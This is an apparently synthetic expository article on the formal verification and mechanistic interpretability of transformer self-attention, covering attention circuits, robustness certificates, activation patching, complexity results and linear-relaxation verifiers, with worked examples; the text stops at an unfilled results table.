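# Formal verification and interpretability of transformer self-attention

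## What does self-attention compute, and what does it mean to verify or explain it?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or patches of an image) and moves information between them by self-attention. For each token, self-attention computes weights over the tokens in the sequence and takes the weighted sum of their contents. The weights depend on the input, so different tokens exchange information in different sentences. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and large language models such as the GPT series build on it.

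Formally verifying a transformer means trying to prove mathematically that it has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Interpretability means trying to explain its behaviour in terms a person can follow. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch most relevant here, works back from the trained weights to the algorithm they carry out.

### One transformer block, step by step

The model has a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. It replaces each input token with its vector and adds another vector that encodes the token's position, because attention alone does not account for word order. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) uses GPT-2 small, an early language model, as a test case. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 entries, and the model passes the vectors through 12 blocks.

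From here on, the model keeps one vector at each position. Every later component reads from these vectors and adds its result to them, so at any depth each vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls these vectors the residual stream.

A block consists of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. In GPT-2, each of them begins with layer normalisation. This operation subtracts from a vector $x$ the mean $\mu$ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain $g$ and bias $b$ entry by entry:

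$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}} + b$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the entries and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The original transformer normalised after each addition to the residual stream instead, so the order differs between models.

The attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, 12 per block in GPT-2 small. Write $z_i$ for the normalised vector at position $i$. Each head multiplies $z_i$ by three learned matrices and obtains a query $q_i = W_Q^\top z_i$, a key $k_i = W_K^\top z_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V^\top z_i$, which in GPT-2 small have 64 entries each. To update position $i$, the head compares the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$ that it may read from. The values hold the content that it will move. The result of each comparison is the attention score, a scaled dot product:

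$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The scaling keeps the scores in a moderate range. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores would leave the next step with gradients too small to train on.

That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into the attention pattern. The head then adds up the values under these weights and maps the sum back to the width of the residual stream with an output matrix $W_O$:

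$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad y_i = W_O^\top \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

For each query, the weights are positive and sum to one. In a model that generates text, a causal mask restricts the sums to positions $j \le i$, so position $i$ receives no information from later positions. Models that classify whole sentences, such as BERT, usually have no such mask.

The block adds the outputs of all its heads to the residual stream, normalises again, and applies the feed-forward layer. This small network (an MLP) acts on each position separately. It applies a linear map to a wider vector, then a nonlinear function, then a linear map back to the original width. The nonlinear function is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; GPT-2 uses a smooth variant. The original model widened vectors from 512 entries to 2,048. The block adds the feed-forward layer's output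 to the residual stream, and the next block begins. After the last block, a final linear map produces the logits, one number for each possible next token or class label, and the largest logit gives the prediction.

### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

The formulas for a head contain four matrices, but these matter only in two pairs. If one leaves out the bias terms, which an extra entry fixed at 1 in every vector can absorb, substitution gives

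$$s_{ij} = z_i^\top M z_j \quad \text{with} \quad M = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\, W_Q W_K^\top$$

for the scores and

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, N z_j \quad \text{with} \quad N = W_O^\top W_V^\top$$

for the output.

Elhage and colleagues introduced this split. The query-key matrix $M$ is the central part of the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The output-value matrix $N$ is the central part of the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a given token. This form is easier to reason about, but it is inefficient for running a model because $M$ and $N$ are far larger than their factors.

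Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment that separates the two circuits. The first run of an attention-only model records every attention pattern, and the second run holds those patterns fixed. Leaving aside layer normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so all the model's remaining nonlinearity comes from how the patterns depend on the input.

### A head with two keys

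For example, a head might read from two positions, with scores 2 and 0 and values 1 and −1. The exponentials of the scores are $e^2 \approx 7.389$ and $e^0 = 1$, which sum to 8.389, so the weights are 0.881 and 0.119. The output is $0.881 \times 1 + 0.119 \times (-1) = 0.762$. Swapping the scores also swaps the weights, which changes the output to −0.762.

Changing the query token can change an attention head's scores even when the head's parameters stay fixed. For example, with keys $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ and no scaling, the query $(1, 0)$ produces scores 2 and 0, while the query $(0, 1)$ produces 0 and 2. The head in effect builds a new mixing matrix for each input, unlike a linear layer, which multiplies every input by the same matrix.

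The attention pattern depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged. For a score difference $\delta$, the output is $\tanh(\delta/2)$, which increases smoothly from −1 to 1.

### What a verifier proves

A verification problem consists of a network $f$, a set $\mathcal{X}$ of inputs and a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of acceptable outputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the claim to be proved as

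$$x \in \mathcal{X} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}$$

The specification consists of the property and the set $\mathcal{X}$ of inputs for which it must hold. When $\mathcal{X}$ is a continuous region, testing cannot prove that the property holds for every input, because the region contains infinitely many points.

The property that researchers verify most often is local robustness: small changes to one particular input $x_0$ must not change the predicted label $c$. As a formula,

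$$\|x - x_0\|_p \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f_c(x) > f_i(x) \ \text{ for all } i \ne c$$

The perturbation radius $\epsilon$ sets the size of the region, and the norm $p$ sets its shape. With $p = \infty$, for example, every entry may move independently by up to $\epsilon$. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) adapts the formula to sentences. It lets the vector of each word in a chosen subset move by up to $\epsilon$ and requires the margin, the correct label's logit minus the largest other logit, to stay above zero. The motivation is an attack that replaces words with synonyms. A proof covers a replacement if the synonym's vector lies inside the region, but each proof applies to only one sentence.

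A verifier can prove robustness by computing a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest margin in the region, without finding that margin exactly. If the bound is positive, the specification holds, and the bound is a certificate. Ataei bounds the worst case from above and calls the distance between the bound and the true worst case the gap. If a verifier provides no limit on this gap, a failed proof may mean that the model is fragile or that the bound is loose.

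A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always determines whether a property holds, given enough time. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" or raise a false alarm by reporting a violation that no input produces. False alarms usually come from over-approximation, where the verifier replaces the true set of possible outputs with a larger set that is easier to compute. If the larger set satisfies the property, so does the true one, but the true set may satisfy the property even when the larger set does not.

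Suppose a perturbation $t$, anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5, shifts the two-key head's scores to $2 + t$ and $t$. The output stays at 0.762. A verifier that stores a separate range for each score records 0.5 to 3.5 for the first and −1.5 to 1.5 for the second. It must then allow for scores of 0.5 and 1.5 at once, which no value of $t$ produces, so its lower bound on the output is −0.462 and it cannot prove that the output is positive. If the range of $t$ is cut into three pieces of width 1, the verifier can prove it, because the recorded scores within each piece differ by at least 1 and the output is therefore at least 0.462. Repeated splitting is one way to make a verifier complete, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Attention layers also multiply input-dependent quantities together, which makes good bounds harder to find than in a feed-forward layer.

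The field's annual contest penalizes wrong answers heavily but does not penalize missing ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout or "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong result. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce an input that shows it, since anyone can check such an input by running the network.

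Even a sound proof applies to an idealised version of the network. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but computers run networks in rounded floating-point arithmetic, where the order of operations can change the last digits. Ladner and colleagues therefore classify counterexamples separately if their outputs meet the conditions only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$. They accept that the verdict on cases very close to the boundary depends on the software.

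### What an explanation claims, and how researchers test it

A mechanistic explanation identifies the components responsible for a behaviour, the role of each, and how they pass information to one another. These components and their connections form a circuit. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Only two components contribute. An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the feed-forward layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize".

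An explanation can be plausible (it sounds right to a person) without being faithful (it matches what the model computes). Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, argue that telling the two apart requires intervening on the model, not just observing it.

Ablation is the simplest intervention. The experimenter removes a component's output, or replaces it with a fixed or sampled value, and measures how much the model's behaviour degrades. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, although zero has no special meaning inside the model and the component may never produce it. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on some other input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that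 varies across the inputs and keep what is constant. For example, if the values in the two-key head are changed from 1 and −1 to 3 and 1, its output is 2.762 for one query and 1.238 for the other. If both queries are equally common, mean ablation replaces each output with 2, which erases only the difference between them. Zero ablation also removes the constant 2, which later layers may depend on.

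Activation patching substitutes values from a run chosen for the purpose. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda run it on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run the Colosseum prompt with one saved activation written over the original, and watch the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". The prompts share their language and grammar, so any effect comes from the part that differs. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives the underlying quantity as a difference of two averages, the natural indirect effect:

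$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(a, M(a))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(a, M(a'))]$$

$Y$ is the outcome, $a$ the input of interest, $a'$ the comparison input and $M$ the component under test. The formula keeps the input at $a$ and gives the component the value it would have had under $a'$.

Writing corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while writing clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. In the Nobel example, the necessity test finds both the head and the neuron, but the sufficiency test finds only the neuron, because the head's output is useless while the vector for "Peace" is still corrupted. Tests of necessity can also make an important head look minor, because some models contain backup heads that take over when it is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup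 compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

Patching results also hold only for the prompts used to produce them, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress. Explanation and proof differ most in which inputs they cover. A robustness certificate covers every input in its region, but it may be only a single positive number that doesn't show which heads produced the margin or why. A circuit does show this, but the usual evidence for it is agreement with the model on a finite sample. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that tiny input perturbations in vision models could make circuits selected by sampling disagree with the model. They turn agreement into a specification that the circuit's output must lie within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full model's output for every input $x$ in a continuous region. In principle, a verifier can then check an explanation the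 same way it checks robustness.

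## Why is attention harder to verify than a feed-forward layer?

A feed-forward layer multiplies every input by the same weights. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of one vector's entries and applies a nonlinear function to it. For a ReLU unit, a verifier needs only the interval $[l, u]$ in which this sum can lie. If $l \ge 0$, the unit outputs the sum unchanged, and if $u \le 0$, it outputs zero. Otherwise there are two cases to consider, and the unit is linear in each. Complete verifiers for ReLU networks work through combinations of these cases and discard as many as they can without examining them.

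In an attention head, the mixing weights themselves depend on the input. Both the query and the key in a score change with the tokens, so the score is a quadratic function of the tokens, and the softmax's normalisation makes every weight depend on every score:

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_l} = a_j\,(\mathbb{1}[j=l] - a_l)$$

Changing one attention score changes every weight in the same softmax, whereas changing the input to one ReLU does not affect the other ReLUs in the layer. An attention head also multiplies each weight by a value that can vary, and the two are related because the same token supplies both the key and the value. A verifier that ignores this relationship loses precision. For example, if $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $x \cdot x$ lies between 0 and 1, but treating the two factors as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1.

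The number of attention scores grows with the square of the sequence length, while the number of feed-forward units grows only in proportion to the length. With a causal mask, a head computes $n(n+1)/2$ scores for $n$ tokens, which is 210 for 20 tokens and 500,500 for 1,000. In GPT-2 small, each score sums 64 products of a query entry and a key entry. Across the model's 144 heads, a 20-token sentence involves 30,240 scores and about 1.9 million of these products, not counting the products of attention weights and values.

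Attention also spreads perturbations across positions. If a specification lets one word vary, a feed-forward layer's output varies only at that word's position. After an attention layer, the output may vary at every position that can attend to the word, so the next block may have many varying queries, keys and values.

### How fast the output can change

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest $L$ such that $\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$ for all pairs of inputs. It gives a simple certificate, because if a model's margin equals $m$ at $x_0$ and has Lipschitz constant $L$, the margin stays positive at every input closer to $x_0$ than $m/L$. A ReLU feed-forward layer always has a finite constant, at most the product of the norms of its two weight matrices.

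The softmax on its own is also well behaved. Ataei proves that

$$\|\sigma(s)-\sigma(s')\|_1 \le \tfrac12\,\mathrm{range}(s-s')$$

where $\sigma(s)$ is the attention pattern for the scores $s$, the left side adds up the absolute changes in all the weights, and the range is the largest score change minus the smallest. The bound is the same for ten keys as for ten thousand. A small change $u$ in the scores moves weight $a_k$ by $a_k(u_k - \bar u)$, where $\bar u$ is the average of $u$ under the pattern. The absolute movements add up to the mean absolute deviation of $u$, which cannot exceed half its range.

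Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product self-attention as a whole has no finite Lipschitz constant when the tokens can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose a head has one-dimensional tokens that each serve as their own query, key and value. The query token is 0, and the other two are $R$ and $-R$. All three scores at the query position are 0, so the values get equal weight and the output is 0. Moving the query token by a small amount $t$ shifts the scores of the other two tokens by $tR$ and $-tR$, and the altered weights then multiply the values $R$ and $-R$. The output changes at a rate of $(1+2R^2)/3$, which is 67 for $R = 10$ and about 6,667 for $R = 100$. The rate grows with $R^2$ because $R$ enters through both the keys and the values. Kim and colleagues propose an alternative, L2 self-attention, that does have a finite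 constant.

Layer normalisation limits the size of the token vectors that each head reads in a trained transformer. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that, when token size is bounded, the Lipschitz constant of self-attention near any given input is at most $C\sqrt n$ for $n$ tokens, where $C$ depends on the head's parameters and the largest allowed token size. Similar bounds hold with a causal mask. In BERT and GPT-2, the measured constant grew like $n^{1/4}$ on text excerpts, but adversarial inputs reached the $\sqrt n$ rate. Making the input 16 times as long would therefore double the constant at the first rate and quadruple it at the second.

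Self-attention maps $n$ tokens to $n$ outputs. If every position attends to the same token, moving that token moves all $n$ outputs, and the Euclidean length of the combined change grows like $\sqrt n$. This growth is compatible with Ataei's bound, which covers only the step from scores to weights at one position.

### One head with two tokens is NP-hard

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change, but it does not give the exact worst case in a region. In a preprint, Ataei studies how hard it is to compute that worst case for a single head with fixed weights. Each token varies within its own convex set, and the goal is to maximise the head's output along one chosen direction, such as its contribution to a logit margin.

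How hard attention is to verify depends on the query. If the query and a key each vary within a box, meaning that every entry has its own interval, verification is NP-hard even with two tokens. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

The proof starts from the maximum cut problem: divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. A known construction turns the graph into a matrix $Q$ for which

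$$\max_{u,\,u' \in \{\pm1\}} u^\top Q\, u' = 4 \times (\text{size of the maximum cut})$$

One such matrix has a column for each vertex and two rows for each edge. The first row has 1 and −1 in the columns of the edge's endpoints, and the second has the signs reversed. The entries of $u'$ assign each vertex to a group, and an edge contributes 4 to the maximum if its endpoints are in different groups and 0 otherwise.

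Ataei places $u$ in the query token and $u'$ in the other token, and lets every entry range from −1 to 1. This does not change the maximum, because the expression is linear in each entry and so reaches its maximum at a corner of the boxes. The query-key matrix contains $Q$ divided by $T$, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The query's score for the other token is therefore $u^\top Q u'/T$, and its score for itself is 0. The values are fixed at 1 for the other token and 0 for the query, so the head outputs

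$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-u^\top Q u'/T}}$$

The output increases with $u^\top Q u'$, so the largest output gives the size of the maximum cut. For a triangle, $T$ is 12 and the best cut crosses two of the three edges, so the largest output is about 0.661. A cut through all three edges would give 0.731. A verifier that could always decide whether such an output can reach 0.7 would also decide whether a graph like this has a cut through all its edges.

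Verifying ReLU networks is also NP-hard, so NP-hardness alone does not set attention apart. Even the same maximum can come from a single ReLU layer. Because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, a layer with two ReLUs per column of $Q$ can compute the sum of the absolute entries of $Q^\top u$, whose largest value over the box equals that maximum. But this layer needs many units. A single ReLU is trivial to maximize over a box, because each entry can be set separately to whichever end of its interval raises the weighted sum, whereas in attention a single dot product between two tokens already makes the problem hard.

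Approximating the worst case is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can return, for every two-token head of this kind, an upper bound that exceeds the true worst case by at most 1/200 of the output range. This holds even if the head's score varies over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. The proof builds on a theorem by Johan Håstad, which shows under the same assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the maximum cut to within a factor better than 16/17. An algorithm that always returned such an upper bound could be used to do so. Ataei did not try to optimise the constant 1/200.

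Scores in trained models readily move this much. In Ataei's tests on GPT-2 small, every normalised token that a head reads could move by up to a set fraction of its length. At 1%, the median bound on the change in the logarithm of an attention weight was 2.65, which allows the weight to grow by a factor of about 14. At 0.1%, the median bound was 0.24. But those tests used balls instead of boxes, and the complexity of computing the worst case over balls is largely unknown. It is easy to compute when there are two tokens, both balls are centred at zero, and the values are fixed. Ataei leaves open the cases with more keys or varying values.

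Hardness results of this kind concern worst-case instances as problems grow, and here the token dimension must grow with the graph. They do not show that any particular trained head is hard to verify.

### Exact answers with a fixed query or listed words

If the query stays fixed, each score depends on only one token and the problem comes apart. Let $h_j$ be the value of token $j$ along the chosen direction. The head's output is the ratio $\sum_j e^{s_j}h_j \,/ \sum_j e^{s_j}$, and it exceeds a number $\lambda$ exactly when $\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda)$ is positive. Each term involves a single token, so a verifier can maximise the terms separately:

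$$H(\lambda) = \sum_j \max_{z_j} \; e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda)$$

$H$ falls steadily as $\lambda$ rises, and the value of $\lambda$ where $H$ crosses zero is the exact worst case. A verifier can find this value to any required precision by bisection.

For example, suppose that the query's own position has score 0 and value −1. The other position has two candidate tokens, one with score 2 and value 1 and one with score 0 and value 3. Then

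$$H(\lambda) = (-1-\lambda) + \max\{e^2(1-\lambda),\; 3-\lambda\}$$

The first candidate gives the output 0.762 from the earlier two-key example. $H(0.762)$ is about 0.476, which is positive, so the other candidate must give a larger output. $H(1)$ is 0, so the worst-case output is 1. The candidate with the lower score gives the larger output because its value is much higher.

With a fixed query, the method handles boxes, ellipsoids and lists of points in polynomial time. Ataei used an implementation of it to solve 17,280 problems covering all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, taking a median of 0.13 seconds each.

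The verifier also handles listed word substitutions when the query varies. It fixes each candidate for the query, solves the resulting problem and keeps the largest answer. For 20 tokens with five candidates each, there are about 95 trillion possible inputs, but the verifier needs only 480 scores. Discrete choice therefore does not make a head hard to verify. The hardness proof needs sets such as boxes, which describe exponentially many corners without listing them.

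This shortcut applies to one head whose tokens vary independently. In the first block, the candidate vectors for each position come from the word list. From the second block on, the vector at each position mixes information from other words, so its possible values no longer form a short list or vary independently of its neighbours.

### Does the difficulty lie in the softmax or in the query-key product?

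*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) argues that transformers are harder to certify than feed-forward networks because the normalised exponential in softmax attention couples all tokens, and existing verifiers lose precision when they approximate it. Ataei argues that the difficulty comes from the product of a varying query with the keys, not from the softmax.

Both papers prove that if the values are fixed and each score is bounded only by its own interval, a verifier can find the exact worst output by sorting the values and checking a short list of cases. *Vertex-Softmax* builds its method on this result. The normaliser couples all the scores, but this alone does not make the problem computationally hard.

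Ataei's other results help separate the effect of the softmax from that of the product of two varying tokens. Fixing the query removes the product but keeps the softmax, and the worst case can then be computed in polynomial time. The maximum cut problem remains even without the softmax, when the task is only to find the largest score. Ataei's account is therefore right as a claim about computational complexity.

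Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi support their claim about the precision verifiers lose in practice with a test on a small attention model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Each image was cut into 16 patches, and every pixel could change by up to 0.03. CROWN, a standard bound-propagation verifier, certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images. Their version, which solves the softmax step exactly, certified 77.8%. Much of the looseness in this setting therefore came from the softmax step, which can be solved exactly with little computation.

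Solving that step exactly cannot recover information that the verifier lost earlier. The loose bound of −0.462 in the earlier two-key example is the exact minimum over the separate score intervals, so a better treatment of the softmax would not improve it. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that, in general, no method that uses only the score intervals can give a tighter bound than theirs. Tightening it further requires information about how scores move together or how scores and values are linked.

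The claims conflict only if "softmax attention" means the softmax function alone and the first claim is about computational hardness. A verifier can lose precision at the softmax, and in some models it loses a lot, but the part that no efficient method can handle in general is in the attention scores.

### Whole models and inputs of any length

So far the number of tokens has been fixed. A feed-forward network has a fixed number of inputs, but a transformer takes sequences of different lengths, and a property may have to hold for all of them. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the simplest question of this kind, which is whether a transformer that accepts or rejects sequences accepts at least one.

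Many verification tasks reduce to this satisfiability question. For example, to prove that a model accepts only messages in which every key is followed by a permitted value, we check whether it accepts any message that breaks this rule. Some explanation tasks have the same form. To find out whether a given set of warning signs always makes a spam filter reject a message, we check whether the filter accepts any message that contains them all.

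The verification question is undecidable for a class of idealised encoders (transformers that read a whole sequence at once), meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every model in the class, however long it runs. These encoders calculate with unlimited precision, receive exact position numbers, and replace the softmax with hardmax, which divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score and gives the rest zero.

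The proof uses a tiling puzzle. Given a finite set of tile types, rules for which tiles may sit next to each other, and a required first and last tile, the puzzle asks whether some triangle of tiles obeys all the rules. The triangle may be of any size, and no algorithm solves every such puzzle. Sälzer and colleagues write the triangle as a sequence, row by row, and construct a four-layer encoder that accepts exactly the valid tilings:

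1. The first two layers work out the row and column of each tile from its position in the sequence.
2. In the third layer, attention heads fetch the previous tile, the next tile and the tile in the same column of the next row. Small feed-forward networks check these neighbours against the rules.
3. The fourth layer collects the results at the last position.

A general method for finding accepted sequences would therefore solve the puzzle. Attention is essential to the construction because it can fetch a tile from a distance that depends on the row. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the sequence length, since the positions and row numbers in the construction still fit in that many bits.

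*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies unique-hard attention, a simpler type of attention in which each head reads only from the highest-scoring position and breaks ties by taking the leftmost or rightmost candidate. These models get information about order only from masks and tie-breaking. Deciding whether such a model accepts any sequence at all is possible but EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory exponential in the size of the model. Deciding whether two such models accept the same sequences is equally hard. For deterministic finite automata, simple machines that read a sequence symbol by symbol, both problems take only polynomial time.

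The hardness comes from counting. A small model can check a sequence such as

$$0000\,a_1\#\;0001\,a_2\#\;0010\,a_3\#\;\cdots\;1111\,a_{16}\#$$

At each # sign, a head finds the previous # sign, and the model checks that the binary number has gone up by one. With $N$ bits, a model whose size grows polynomially in $N$ can keep track of $2^N$ columns, which is more than a million for $N = 20$. If the letters are tiles and the count restarts for each row, a head can find the tile in the same column of the previous row by attending to the most recent position with the same number. The model can then check a puzzle with exponentially many columns and any number of rows.

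Bergsträßer and colleagues use such puzzles to encode a machine that counts through all numbers with $2^n$ bits. The resulting model's size is polynomial in $n$, but the shortest sequence it accepts has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols. This bound is over 4 billion for $n = 5$ and has more than 300 digits for $n = 10$. If the property being checked is that the model accepts no sequence, the model violates it, but no test on sequences of practical length would reveal this.

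The table shows how the result depends on the model and the inputs. NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

| Model | Sequences | Is any sequence accepted? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardmax, unlimited or logarithmic precision | any length | undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Hardmax, unlimited precision | up to $n$ tokens, $n$ written in unary | NP-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
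| Hardmax, unlimited precision | up to $n$ tokens, $n$ written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Softmax or hardmax, fixed number of bits, repeating position codes | any length | in NEXPTIME | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Fixed number of bits, any position codes | any length | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Unique-hard attention | any length | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
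| Unique-hard attention, each head reads only earlier positions and takes the leftmost on ties | any length | in NEXPTIME | Bergsträßer and colleagues |

Limiting the precision restores decidability because the model can then distinguish only finitely many numbers. In the encoders that Sälzer and colleagues consider, any accepted sequence beyond a certain length contains a stretch that can be removed without causing the model to reject it. If the model accepts any sequence, it therefore accepts one of at most exponential length, so a search up to that length determines whether it accepts anything. These encoders have no masks and do not break ties by position, so this length bound does not apply to unique-hard attention.

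### How far the idealisations apply

Real transformers use softmax and a fixed number of bits, so not every row of the table applies to them. Sälzer and colleagues' hardness proofs rely on hardmax, and they leave open whether undecidability extends to softmax. Bergsträßer and colleagues report that later work has shown that verification is also undecidable for softmax attention without position encodings when the precision is finite but has no upper limit. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) describes the related result that verifying C-RASP programs is undecidable. C-RASP is a formal language that matches softmax transformers whose precision is bounded everywhere except inside the attention computation.

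The EXPSPACE result also does not automatically apply to softmax attention, although it holds even if the unique-hard model uses a fixed number of bits. Unique-hard models can recognise every set of sequences that fixed-precision softmax models can, and possibly more, so a hardness result for unique-hard models may not hold for softmax models. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compactly softmax models can describe such sets. Expressiveness also depends on which idealisation is used. According to *Unique Hard Attention* (2025), averaging over tied positions makes hard attention strictly more expressive when precision is unlimited, but at finite precision the comparison depends on which tied position the unique-hard head selects.

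All these proofs use specially constructed weights. They rule out an efficient method that works for every model, but they do not show that training produces models containing huge counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode such counters, since those transformers may be easier to verify.

A specification with a finite list of inputs avoids undecidability, because a verifier can run the model on each input and check the result. There may still be too many inputs to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens. The NP-completeness result in the table shows that limiting sequence length does not make verification tractable in general, even with a more efficient search than trying every sequence.

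Because attention is continuous, a verifier can settle any specification over a perturbation region at a fixed sequence length by repeatedly splitting the region, unless the worst-case margin is exactly zero. The computation required can grow exponentially with the number of entries that vary, and each perturbed token in GPT-2 small has 768 such entries.

As Sälzer and colleagues note, undecidability rules out only methods that are fully automatic, sound and complete. A verifier that may answer "unknown" can still handle inputs of any length. Ataei's approximation result also applies to incomplete verifiers. If P ≠ NP, any sound polynomial-time verifier must give loose bounds on some heads with just two tokens.

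## How do verifiers bound the query-key scores?

When a query and a key both vary, the products that make up their attention score are not linear. Most transformer verifiers use linear relaxation, which replaces each product with linear functions that provably lie below and above it. A verifier can add linear functions, substitute one into another, and find their minimum over a perturbation region with a single formula.

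### Four planes around a product

Suppose earlier steps have shown that $x$ lies in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$. Then $x - l_x$ and $u_y - y$ cannot be negative, so $(x-l_x)(u_y-y) \ge 0$. Multiplying this out gives an upper bound on $xy$ that is linear in $x$ and $y$. The other three pairs of distances to the edges give one more upper plane and two lower planes:

$$U_1 = u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y, \qquad U_2 = l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y$$

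$$L_1 = l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y, \qquad L_2 = u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y$$

For example, let $x$ lie between −1 and 1 and $y$ between 0 and 2. The upper planes for $xy$ are $U_1 = 2x - y + 2$ and $U_2 = y$. At (0.5, 0.5), the product is 0.25, and $U_2$ is the tighter bound at 0.5, compared with 2.5 for $U_1$. At (−1, 2), $U_1$ is tighter because it equals the product, −2, while $U_2$ is 2. Neither plane is tighter everywhere because each is exact along two edges of the box and loosest at the corner where the other two edges meet.

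The smaller of the two upper planes at each point is the tightest concave upper bound on the product. But this minimum is not linear, and a score with 64 products, as in GPT-2 small, would have $2^{64}$ combinations of planes. Verifiers therefore use one plane above and one below each product.

### The first verifier for transformers

In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented what they believed to be the first robustness verifier for transformers. They looked for the planes with the smallest average error over the box. Both upper planes have the same average error, as do both lower planes, so they chose $U_1$ and $L_1$.

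To bound a score, their verifier adds up the planes for its products and replaces each query and key entry with its own linear bound in terms of the input. Where an entry has a positive coefficient, an upper bound on the score uses the entry's upper bound; where the coefficient is negative, it uses the lower one. At the end, the verifier has a linear lower bound $w \cdot x + b$ on the margin. Its minimum over a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x_0$ is

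$$w \cdot x_0 + b - \epsilon \|w\|_q \quad \text{with} \quad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1$$

Shi and colleagues started from CROWN, which works backwards from a late layer. It bounds that layer with a linear function of the layer before, substitutes the earlier layer's bounds, and repeats until it reaches the input. Going backwards tends to give tighter bounds because positive and negative weights can cancel. In attention, however, every position depends on every other, so the verifier needs a matrix of coefficients for each pair of positions. For $m$ sub-layers and $n$ positions, it computes on the order of $m^2n^2$ matrices.

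Their remedy is to run a forward pass through each attention layer, storing bounds on the queries, keys, values and scores as linear functions of only the perturbed words. This takes little computation when few words vary. A backward pass from a later layer then stops at the nearest attention layer and uses the stored functions to go directly to the input, which cuts the number of matrices to order $m^2n$. On small models trained on Yelp reviews, with one word perturbed within an $\ell_2$ ball, the combined method certified an average radius of 0.946 in 26 seconds. A fully backward pass reached 0.947 in 140 seconds, and a fully forward pass reached only 0.599 in 12 seconds.

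The main experiments used sentiment classifiers with one to three layers and four heads per layer, trained on Yelp or on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The table gives average radii over ten sentences per model when one word may move within an $\ell_2$ ball. Interval bounds keep only a separate range for each number. The last column shows the distance to the closest vocabulary word that changes the label, which is an upper bound on the true robust radius.

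| Model | Interval bounds | Shi and colleagues | Nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|
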